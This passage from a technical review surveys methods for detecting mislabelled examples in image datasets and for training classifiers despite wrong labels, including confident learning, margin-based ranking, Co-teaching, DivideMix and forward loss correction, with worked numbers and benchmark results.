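Northcutt and colleagues compared five rules for choosing which images to remove. The crudest removes every image whose predicted class differs from its label. The default removes the images in the off-diagonal cells of the count matrix, 13 in this case. "Prune by class" uses the scaled matrix and removes the 6 images labelled "cat" and the 10 labelled "dog" that have the lowest probability for their own label. "Prune by noise rate" takes each pair of given and likely class and first removes the images whose probability for the likely class exceeds that for the given class by the most. With two classes, these two rules pick the same images because the probabilities sum to one, but with more classes they can differ. The fifth rule removes only the images that both would remove. Before retraining, the auditor gives each class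 more weight to make up for the removed images. Here the matrix gives an estimated 64 true cats, 54 of them correctly labelled, so each remaining cat counts 64/54, or about 1.19, times.

The flags are provably exact, up to rounding, under fairly strict conditions. The chance of a labelling error must depend only on the true class. The ideal probability of a label is then the share of the example's true class that receives that label, so if 90% of cats are labelled "cat", the ideal cat probability is 0.9 for every cat. The network's probability can be wrong by a different amount for each image, but it must fall on the same side of the threshold as the ideal one. With a threshold of 0.8, a cat can score 0.81 but not 0.79. No example may reach two thresholds at once, and each label must be more likely for images of its own class than for images of any other class. Pair noise above 50% violates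 the last condition.

To test the method, Northcutt and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 labels at random, with different rates for different pairs of classes. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags. With 20% noise, the default rule had a precision of 67% to 70% and a recall of 86% to 88%. At the low end of both ranges, it would flag about 12,800 of 50,000 images and find 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels. With 40% noise, precision was 77% to 78% and recall was 84% to 91%. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% at 20% noise and from 60.2% to 86.7% at 40%. At 70% noise, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%, though pruning by noise rate instead of the default rule raised it to 41.0%.

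Human labeling errors are harder to find than random flips. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Confident learning estimated 2% to 6% where human review found 11.8%, and with default settings it found under a quarter of the wrong labels. The errors are systematic, with 31.3% of the labels wrong in the "letter" category and 1.5% in "resume". If a certain kind of letter is usually labeled "memo", every network in the cross-validation learns this from the other pages and confidently predicts "memo" for the held-out ones, so the wrong labels look correct. The best published model scores 98.8% on this benchmark, which it could hardly do without reproducing most of the wrong labels.

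Duplicates can cause cross-validation to miss wrong labels in a similar way. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. If two copies of a page share a wrong label and are in different folds, the network can memorize the label from one copy and predict it for the other.

### Average margins and a fake class

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found wrong labels using the average margin, which doesn't require cross-validation. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the largest other logit, and it is averaged over the training epochs. The margin of a mislabelled image tends to stay negative until the network memorizes the label.

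The cutoff below which a margin makes a label suspect is hard to choose, because margins vary between datasets. With 40% noise, the average margins ran from about −4 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from −7 to 5 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative margin. Pleiss and colleagues set the cutoff by mislabelling some examples on purpose. They moved a random $N/(c+1)$ of the $N$ examples into a made-up class, where $c$ is the number of real classes. With 50,000 images and ten classes, that is 4,545 images labelled "class 11". These images have nothing in common, so the network can fit them only by memorizing them, much as it would with wrong labels. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of their average margins, and the auditor flags every other example at or below it.

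Training stops at the first cut in the learning rate, before the network has memorized much. Images that cannot be checked in the first run are checked in a second run with different planted images. The two half-length runs together take about as much computation as training one network normally.

When the rate of uniform noise was high, precision and recall were both at least 90%. Finding a few wrong labels among many right ones was harder. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% error of a network trained only on the correct labels. Removing flagged images helped less on real data. On WebVision50, which has about 100,000 images labelled by web search terms, the method removed 17.8% of the data and the error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, it removed 2.7% of the data and the error rose from 24.2% to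 24.4%.

Systematic noise also breaks the threshold method. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give a bird a probability of about 0.6 for bird and 0.4 for dog, so a mislabelled bird has only a slightly negative margin. The planted images get a probability of about 1/11 for their fake class and much lower margins, so the cutoff is too low to catch the mislabelled birds. With 40% pair noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best method in the comparison reached 16.0%.

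Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors by letting each flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels. At that setting every wrong label that a detector misses corresponds to one correct label that it flags, so precision equals recall. No method won everywhere. The most reliable was a variant of the average margin that first averages the probabilities over all epochs and then scores

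$$\max_{k \neq y} \log \bar p_k - \log \bar p_y,$$

where a high score suggests a wrong label. Out-of-sample predictions clearly helped confident learning but not most other methods. An auditor who can afford only one training run can therefore still get a good ranking by recording the predictions as training goes along. According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), calibrating the network also helps detectors of this kind.

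### Correct labels that look wrong

Confident learning and the average margin both flag a label when the rest of the data does not support it. They can therefore also flag a correctly labelled photo of a rare dog breed, because few other images resemble it. Pleiss and colleagues tested the INCV filter, which repeats cross-validation several times, on the unaltered CIFAR-100. It removed 27.4% of the images, and the test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%, most likely because many of the removed images were hard but useful examples.

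A stricter filter gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Guo looked at the 1,892 ImageNet images whose labels disagreed with the predictions of all 66 classifiers in one group. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 recognised. 11.1% of all labels were wrong, so this filter caught only about a fifth of the errors.

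Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, try to rescue the hard examples by looking at the direction in which the network's probabilities move. Early in training, the probability of the true class tends to rise faster than that of any other class, even if it is still low. For a hard picture of a dog it might creep up from 0.1 to 0.3 while every other class gains less. For a cat with the label "dog", the cat probability rises a little faster. The method therefore tracks the gap between the given label $y$ and each other class $c$ over the epochs $t$:

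$$d_c(t) = p_y(t) - p_c(t).$$

The Mann–Kendall test then checks whether each gap has an upward trend. It compares every pair of epochs, adds 1 if the later gap is larger and subtracts 1 if it is smaller. With $S$ for the total over $n$ epochs, the statistic for a positive $S$ is

$$Z = \frac{S-1}{\sqrt{n(n-1)(2n+5)/18}}.$$

The method accepts the label if the smallest $Z$ over all the other classes exceeds 2.33, which corresponds to a significance level of 1%. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs of epochs, and the gap must be larger at the later epoch in at least 284 of them. Only the order of the values matters, so one erratic epoch has little effect.

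Confidence tracking is added to another selector. After every epoch, an example stays in the training set if either of them accepts it. Pan and colleagues measured the share of correctly labeled examples that were kept on CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise. Adding confidence tracking raised this share from 69.3% to 82.4% for a selector that keeps examples with a small loss, from 84.1% to 85.6% for the average margin, and from 84.8% to 90.3% for DIST, which judges each example against its own earlier confidence. Precision stayed about the same.

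Average test accuracy over eight combinations of dataset and noise rose modestly, from 76.9% to 78.5% for the small-loss selector, from 76.9% to 77.6% for the average margin and from 77.9% to 78.5% for DIST. Most of the gain came from noise that confuses similar classes. With 40% of this noise on CIFAR-100, the small-loss selector went from 65.3% to 68.8%, whereas DIST gained nothing with symmetric noise. The trend test would also accept wrong labels once the network starts to memorize them, unless the other selector had already removed most of them.

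### Error rates in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten popular datasets and paid online workers to check the examples it flagged. Five workers saw each flagged example, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The checking cost $1,623.

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed wrong, of those checked | Estimated share of wrong labels |
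|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 of 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |
| 20news (online posts) | 93 | 82 of 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
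| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 of 307 | 1.35% |

The error rates average 3.3%, and they are lower bounds because the workers checked only examples that confident learning had flagged. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. On CIFAR-100, the average-margin method improved accuracy by removing 13% of the training images. That is about twice the share of test labels that the workers rejected, so the method probably removed many ambiguous images whose labels were correct.

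### Checking what the audit missed

Checking the flagged examples measures precision. To measure recall, people also have to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the audit flags a share $f$ of the data, a share $P$ of the flagged labels is wrong, and a share $M$ of the unflagged labels is wrong, then

$$\text{noise rate} = fP + (1-f)M, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{fP}{fP + (1-f)M}.$$

Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 for the online workers, and rejected 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Confident learning had flagged 10.9% of the images, so the noise rate is about 19%, three times the figure in the table, and the recall is only about 24%. The 16.0% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

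The same numbers show why counting flags is a poor way to estimate the noise rate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives the relation

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{noise rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}},$$

so the count is right only when precision and recall happen to be equal. In that work's own audit of trained networks, the flagged share matched the noise rate until the networks fitted the wrong labels and fell below it afterwards. For one network on CIFAR-10, it was between 54% and 96% of the true rate. Nearly all the flags were correct, so the auditor could still use the flagged share as a lower bound. Most of the missed labels were easily confused ones. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, the audit found 97% of the labels that had moved to a random species but only 49% of those that had moved to a related one.

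Checking a random sample of labels helps estimate a dataset's error rate, even without any method for flagging suspect labels. Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* cites a review in which a dermatologist checked 504 random images from a skin-disease dataset and rejected 3.4% of the labels, so the true error rate is roughly 2% to 5%. For another quarter of the images, the photograph alone was not enough to confirm the diagnosis. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) added the error rate from a control sample to its audit of test questions for models that take images and text. It estimated that nearly one question in ten is wrong or ambiguous in POPE, a set of questions about which objects appear in a picture.

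How many labels are wrong also depends on what counts as wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new annotation of the ImageNet validation set, with a box around each visible object. Guo counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong by that annotation and 15.7% by an older relabelling. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. The experts' figure is higher partly because they counted an image as an error if it also showed a second class, as 9.1% of the unflagged images did. Using a stricter definition of error, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) re-annotated 625 of the classes and found that about 5% of the images fit no ImageNet class. In object detection, the label may be missing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found 8.0% more objects than the original annotators had marked in the training images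 of Pascal VOC, and 9.2% more in the validation images.

Large pretrained models can do some of the checking, but their reliability varies a great deal. Guo used two vision-language models to find wrong labels. On the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, their precision was 0.86 and their recall 0.68, measured against human relabelling. The precision was high partly because 61% of the labels in this sample were wrong. If the models flagged correct labels at the same rate across the whole validation set, only about a third of their flags would be right, though ordinary images are probably easier to judge. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier gets them wrong, recall was only 0.07, although a human annotator working blind found 10% of the labels wrong.

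### Correcting or removing

After people confirm that a label is wrong, the auditor still has to decide how to fix it. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors that the workers confirmed, they agreed on a single replacement for 1,428. They saw both the given class and the suggested one in 597 images, saw neither in 293, and reached no majority on 598. A single new label therefore works for about half of these images, and the others need several labels, a soft label or removal.

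In a training set, removal is the simpler choice and can help even if some of the removed labels were correct, as the retraining results show. The correct labels lost this way mostly belong to rare and difficult examples, so it makes sense for people to check those first. In a test set, wrong labels can distort the comparison between models. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on the 1,428 correctable images. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The correction method may explain some of this, since the workers chose between the old label and one particular network's prediction. On the whole ImageNet test set, removing the errors hardly changed the ranking, but they estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors rose from about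 3% to 9%.

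## Training a classifier when some labels are wrong

An audit before training rarely finds every wrong label, and checking millions of labels by hand may cost too much, so training has to keep the network from memorizing the errors that remain. One approach, sample selection, updates the network only on examples whose labels look right, and sometimes keeps the suspicious images without their labels. The other, loss correction, keeps every labeled example but changes the loss to allow for possible errors. Both approaches assume that nobody has tampered with the images. Adversarial training with wrong labels raises further problems.

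### The small-loss rule and Co-teaching

Networks learn common patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so an example with a small loss early in training probably has a correct label. Under the small-loss rule, the trainer drops the examples with the largest losses in each batch and updates the network on the rest. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the trainer would typically drop 20% of the batch.

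A network that selects its own training examples by their loss tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose a dim picture of a ship is labeled "truck", and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6. The loss is only 0.51, so the picture stays in the batch. The update raises the probability of "truck", which lowers the loss, so the picture is selected again next time. Conversely, a difficult picture with a correct label can start with a high loss, so the network does not train on it and its loss stays high.

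Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks at once and let each select examples for the other. The networks share an architecture but start from different random weights, so they tend to make different mistakes. If network A wrongly keeps the ship, it is network B that trains on the label "truck". B may well have a high loss on the ship and leave it out of the examples it selects for A, so A's mistake does not immediately lower A's own loss. The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch $T$ is

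$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min(T/10,\, 1),$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate. With a rate of 45% and batches of 128 pictures, they keep all 128 at the very start, 99 in epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10. The filter tightens gradually because the networks have memorized little in the first few epochs and can safely learn from everything.

On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, ordinary training ended at 49.5% accuracy. MentorNet, in which one network learns from its own small-loss examples, reached 58.1%, and Co-teaching, which uses two networks, reached 72.6%. With 50% symmetric noise, the gap was much smaller, with MentorNet at 71.1% and Co-teaching at 74.0%. This makes sense because pair noise gives all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label, which a network can easily mistake for a pattern.

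Han and colleagues used the true noise rate in their experiments, but a practitioner would have to estimate it, and an audit can easily underestimate it by half. Accuracy depends heavily on this estimate. On handwritten digits with 45% pair noise, dropping 34% of each batch gave 77.9% accuracy, dropping 45% gave 87.6%, dropping 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping 68% gave 69.5%. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate can therefore help, but dropping much more can reduce accuracy.

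Dropping a fixed share of each batch also ignores differences in how many wrong labels the batches contain, as Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*. With 20% noise, a random batch of 128 contains about 26 wrong labels on average, but the number can be as low as 17 or as high as 34. Dropping 26 examples from every batch therefore removes correct labels from some batches and leaves wrong ones in others.

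### DivideMix

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) replaced the fixed share with an estimate of the probability that each example's label is right. It also kept the pictures with suspect labels and discarded only the labels.

Training begins with a warm-up on all the data, which lasts ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. After the warm-up, correctly labelled examples mostly have small losses and wrongly labelled ones large losses. The warm-up works less well when examples are mislabelled as similar classes, because the network quickly fits the wrong labels and becomes overconfident, and nearly all the losses shrink towards zero. For this kind of noise, Li and colleagues subtract the entropy of the prediction from the warm-up loss, which penalises confident predictions and spreads the losses out again.

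At the start of each later epoch, each network computes its loss on every training example. An algorithm then fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to these losses, one for the clean examples and one for the noisy ones. Each curve has a weight $\pi$, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with loss $\ell$ is clean is

$$w(\ell) = \frac{\pi_c\, N(\ell; \mu_c, \sigma_c)}{\pi_c\, N(\ell; \mu_c, \sigma_c) + \pi_n\, N(\ell; \mu_n, \sigma_n)},$$

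where $N$ is the height of the Gaussian curve and $c$ and $n$ stand for clean and noisy.

Suppose the clean part has a weight of 0.7, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noisy part has a weight of 0.3, a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An example has a loss of 0.8, which means that the network gives its label a probability of 0.45. The loss is two standard deviations above the clean mean and two below the noisy mean, so the exponential factors are equal and cancel. The probability that the label is clean then depends only on each part's weight divided by its standard deviation, which is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the clean part and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the noisy part. That probability is 2.33/(2.33 + 0.5), or 0.82.

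The usual cutoff is 0.5, so this example keeps its label. As the loss rises further, the mixture's probability that the label is correct falls steeply, to 0.35 at a loss of 1.0 and below 0.001 at a loss of 1.5, where the network still gives the label a probability of 0.22. The mixture therefore treats a correctly labelled but difficult picture with that loss as almost certainly mislabelled.

As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the division that the other one made. For an example that keeps its label, the target is a blend of the label $y$ and the network's own prediction $p$, averaged over two randomly altered copies of the picture:

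$$\bar y = w\,y + (1-w)\,p.$$

If the example picture is labeled "truck" and the network predicts 0.45 for "truck" and 0.55 for "ship", the blend of label and prediction is 0.90 for "truck" and 0.10 for "ship". DivideMix then sharpens this target by squaring each value and rescaling the results to sum to one, which gives 0.99 and 0.01. For a suspicious example, DivideMix uses only the average of both networks' predictions, sharpened in the same way.

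Finally, DivideMix blends every picture and its target with those of another picture drawn at random from the batch. The loss is cross-entropy for the labelled part plus a weighted squared error for the suspicious part. Li and colleagues set the weight to 150 on CIFAR-100 with at least 50% noise. They set it to zero on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise, and on two large datasets collected from the web. When the weight is zero, suspicious pictures affect training only when DivideMix blends them into labelled ones.

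DivideMix greatly reduces memorization of wrong labels. With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training peaked at 62.9% test accuracy and ended at 26.1%, while DivideMix peaked at 93.2% and averaged 92.9% over the last ten epochs. Symmetric noise here means redrawing 80% of the labels at random, which leaves some of them correct, so only 72% were wrong. When 80% were wrong, DivideMix reached 79.8%.

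Apart from the benefit of averaging, the second network helps little when there is little noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, training one network instead of two lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, but 2.1 of these were lost because there were no longer two networks' answers to average at test time, and averaging would help any classifier. With 90% noise, the loss was 3.8 points, and averaging explained only 1.6 of them. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing the blended targets lowered accuracy most, from 93.4% to 87.7%, probably because more wrong labels get past the mixture when errors confuse similar classes.

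Training took 5.2 hours on CIFAR-10, against 4.3 for an improved version of Co-teaching, and dividing the data used up over a third of each epoch. Sun and colleagues object that this extra pass becomes a burden on large datasets. Their method instead selects examples within each batch by measuring how far each prediction is from its label. It also uses each example's nearest neighbours and sets a separate threshold for each class. Pictures that belong to none of the classes go in a separate category, since any guessed label for them would be wrong.

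### Intervals instead of single losses

Co-teaching and DivideMix judge an example by its current loss. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that this loss is uncertain in two ways. It fluctuates between epochs, so a single value may be unrepresentative. And a large loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the network has seldom trained on such examples.

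They deal with the first problem by averaging the losses from several recent epochs and reducing the influence of extreme values. One version passes each loss through the function $\psi(\ell) = \log(1 + \ell + \ell^2/2)$, which leaves a loss of 0.2 almost unchanged but reduces a loss of 7 to 3.5. Another version removes outlying losses before averaging.

For the second problem, they rank examples by the lower end of a confidence interval around the average. The interval is wide for an example that the network has seldom selected. In the first version, the score is

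$$\ell^* = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\psi(\ell_i) \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2\big(t + \sigma^2 \log(2t)/t^2\big)}{n_t - \sigma^2},$$

where $t$ is the number of recorded losses, $n_t$ is how many of those times the example was among the selected ones, and $\sigma^2$ controls the width of the interval. The examples with the lowest scores go into training.

With five recorded losses and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, an example with a steady loss of 0.8 that the network selected all five times scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. An example with a steady loss of 1.2 that it selected only once scores 1.07 − 0.56 = 0.51. The second example ranks ahead of the first despite its larger loss, so the network trains on it. If its label is right, its loss should fall quickly, because it fits the patterns in the rest of the data, and it will stay in the training set because its loss is low. If the label is wrong, the loss should fall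 more slowly. Each selection also narrows the interval, so the example soon loses the advantage of having been selected rarely.

The size of the second chance depends almost entirely on $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ were 0.001, the seldom-chosen example would gain only 0.005 and still be left out. In theory $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses, but Xia and colleagues choose it from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 by checking accuracy on noisy held-out data. The intervals are therefore useful for ranking examples, but the probability that they contain the true average loss is unknown.

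On balanced data, the interval score improved only slightly on Co-teaching. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.0% to 78.3% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 79.9% to 82.0% with 20% input-dependent noise. The method helped far more when some classes were rare. Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4, then added 10% asymmetric noise. The rare digits made up only 0.09% of the examples selected by Co-teaching, compared with 0.60% of those selected by the interval score. Accuracy with the interval score was nearly 30 points higher than with the competing methods. Selecting examples by small loss can mistake rare examples for mislabeled ones, so the strongest reason to use intervals is that a dataset has rare classes.

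### Conformal margins

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, add an uncertainty term to whatever loss the trainer already uses, with no second network and no estimate of the noise rate. The term starts from the margin $M$, which is the probability of the given label minus the largest probability of any other class. In each batch, the method finds a threshold $\hat\tau$ below which a chosen share $\alpha$ of the margins falls. It then adds the following term, averaged over the batch and multiplied by a weight:

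$$-M \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{M - \hat\tau}{s}\right).$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $s$ sets how steeply. Suppose the threshold is −0.3 and $s$ is 0.1. An example with a margin of 0.6 gets a weight close to 1, so training pushes its margin higher. An example with a margin of −0.8 gets a weight of 0.007 and has almost no effect on the term.

Shi and colleagues set the threshold with a method from conformal prediction, a technique for building sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Their classifier has no such guarantee, because they borrow only the method for setting the threshold. They tested the term with five existing losses on six datasets. It raised accuracy in every combination, by up to 3.39%, and did not hurt performance when all the labels were right.

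The method is easy to add, but it gives only limited protection against wrong labels because the original loss still trains the network on every label, including those with very low margins. A wrong label that the network has already memorized has a large positive margin, so the extra term would reinforce it. The trainer also has to choose $\alpha$ on validation data. A larger value filters out more wrong labels but also more correct ones, so $\alpha$ partly controls how many labels are filtered out, as the noise rate does in Co-teaching.

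### Forward correction

Loss correction starts from the transition matrix $T$, which holds the rate $T_{ij}$ at which true class $i$ receives the label $j$. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) described two ways to use it. In forward correction, the network predicts the true class, the matrix converts this into a prediction of the *label*, and the loss compares the converted prediction with the label that the example actually has:

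$$L = -\log \sum_i T_{iy}\, p_i.$$

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and 20% of the labels in each are flipped. The network gives a picture probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The probability that the picture is labeled "cat" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the correction turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.74, 0.26). If the label is "dog", the loss is 1.35 instead of 2.30. That loss cannot exceed 1.61, however high a probability the network gives to cat, because a fifth of cats are labeled "dog".

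The gradient also becomes weaker. Its term for each logit changes from $p_k - y_k$ to $p_k - q_k$, where

$$q_k = \frac{T_{ky}\,p_k}{\sum_j T_{jy}\,p_j}$$

is the probability that the true class is $k$, given both the prediction and the label. For the picture labelled "dog", $q$ is 0.69 for cat and 0.31 for dog. The update pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.21, compared with 0.9 in ordinary training.

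Patrini and colleagues proved that forward correction leads to the same classifier as training on correct labels would, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network, and a known, invertible $T$. Their other method, backward correction, multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$, which gives the right loss on average. In the example, the corrected loss is 3.03 if the label is "dog" and −0.63 if it is "cat". Weighted 20% and 80%, these average to the uncorrected loss of 0.105. Negative losses can make training unstable, and forward correction did better in their experiments.

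Correction matters most for ambiguous pictures. Suppose that 20% of cats are labelled "dog" but dogs are always labelled correctly, and that 55% of pictures of a certain kind show a cat. Only 44% of them will be labelled "cat", so a network trained without correction would learn to predict "dog" for these pictures, even with unlimited data. With forward correction, it would learn the true 55% probability of a cat.

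The trainer usually has to estimate the matrix. Patrini and colleagues assume that every class has at least one picture that unmistakably belongs to it. If 20% of cats are labeled "dog", a network trained on the noisy labels should give the clearest cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", which is the cat row of the matrix. But if the network has memorized its labels, it will give that picture a probability near 1 for "cat", and the estimated matrix will show almost no noise. Han and colleagues found that forward correction with an estimated matrix beat Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, at 84.6% accuracy against 82.3%. With 45% pair noise, forward correction scored 6.6%, which is worse than random guessing.

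### Why exact flip rates are not enough

Researchers mostly blamed such failures on poor estimates of the matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested this explanation by giving the method the exact flip rates. Accuracy at first rose above that of ordinary training, but as training went on it fell back to the same poor level.

The proof of forward correction assumes unlimited data, whereas a real dataset usually has one label per picture. For the picture labelled "dog", the loss is 1.35 at (0.9, 0.1) and falls to its minimum of 0.22 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 1. The weaker gradient only makes the network memorise the label more slowly. Feng and colleagues proved that under symmetric noise, a network that minimises the loss on each picture separately makes the same predictions with or without the correction. It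 is fully confident in all of them, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

How far accuracy falls depends on the training recipe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used exact flip rates in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*. After 200 epochs, their forward-corrected networks were only 0.5 to 3.6 points less accurate than networks they had stopped training early. The gap was largest with 80% noise on CIFAR-10.

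Limiting what the network can memorize helps forward correction when many labels are wrong. Feng and colleagues pretrained a network without labels, froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, using forward correction and blended images. With 90% symmetric noise, this reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.0% and 31.5% for DivideMix. With 20% noise, freezing the network lowered accuracy, and the method reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for DivideMix. Training the whole network instead gave 95.6% with 20% noise but only 68.5% with 90%.

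More labels per picture also help. When Feng and colleagues used ten labels per picture instead of one, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of a network trained on only the correct labels, and its calibration was much better. Repeated labels bring training closer to the conditions of the proof, because the network can no longer fit a picture by memorizing a single label.

Zhang and colleagues also use the probabilities $q$ to add a term when the most likely true class differs from the label, as with the picture labelled "dog". The term pushes the logit of the most likely class above the largest other logit. The push is proportional to the gap between the two largest values of $q$, here 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. If two classes are almost tied, the push is close to zero, so an uncertain correction does little damage.

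With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the term raised the accuracy of forward correction from 68.4% to 75.4%. When Zhang and colleagues gave every disagreement the same weight, accuracy was 72.6%, so more than half of the gain came from the push itself. Weighting the push by the gap in the network's own probabilities, without the matrix, gave 74.1%. The term made training 6.4% slower.

### When the error depends on the picture

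A single matrix assumes that every picture of a cat has the same probability of each wrong label, whereas a model of input-dependent noise gives each picture $x$ its own matrix $T(x)$. With ten classes, a single matrix has 90 free parameters. Separate matrices for 50,000 pictures would have 4.5 million, which would have to be estimated from 50,000 labels.

Even unlimited labels from the same annotators may not show which labels are wrong. Suppose they label a certain kind of picture "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. The pictures may be ambiguous, with every label correct, or they may all show cats that the annotators mislabel 40% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that estimating such matrices is generally impossible without strong assumptions.

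Practical methods therefore add assumptions or extra information. Patrini and colleagues describe a system with two networks, one to classify the picture and one to predict which type of noise affected its label, and note that such systems often need a small set of correct labels. Shi and colleagues list other methods that assume a particular causal structure behind the errors or use features from a strong pretrained network. Input-dependent noise also hurts sample selection, which needs no model of the errors. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Co-teaching scored 78.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and 73.3% with 40% input-dependent noise.

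Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, reduce the problem to one number per example, a trust value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The training target is $\alpha$ times the label plus $1-\alpha$ times the network's own prediction, and gradient descent adjusts $\alpha$ along with the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$-\log p_y - H(p),$$

the loss on the given label minus the entropy of the prediction. Trust in a label therefore falls only if its loss is larger than the network's general uncertainty would explain. If the network gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, the loss and the entropy are both 2.3, and this term leaves the trust value alone. The small-loss rule would probably drop such an example, although the network has no evidence against its label.

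After five epochs, LiNC fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the trust values, one each for wrong, ambiguous and clean labels, and corrects only the labels it classes as wrong. In early experiments, a two-part mixture like DivideMix's changed many correct labels in borderline cases. On one medical dataset with 20% of the labels wrong, the trust values separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the average margin and 0.79 for the interval score of Xia and colleagues. On skin images with 50% noise, the accuracy of ordinary training peaked at 75.3% and ended at 56.5%, while LiNC reached 79.3% and stayed there. On tissue images, LiNC's peak accuracy was no higher than that of ordinary training, but it fell less afterwards. The noise in all these tests was symmetric, so they do not show how well LiNC handles errors concentrated on difficult images.

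### Accuracy on synthetic and human errors

The table compares recent results on synthetic noise and on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are the CIFAR images relabelled by people. "Worst" is the hardest version of CIFAR-10N and uses a wrong label if any of three annotators gave one. The first four rows come from *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The last two come from Zhang and colleagues, who used exact flip rates for the synthetic noise and estimated rates for the human labels. ProMix, PSSCL and UNICON are newer systems that, like DivideMix, combine sample selection with other training techniques.

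| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 79.3 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| PSSCL | 95.6 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 74.2 |
| UNICON | 93.7 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 93.7 | 65.7 |
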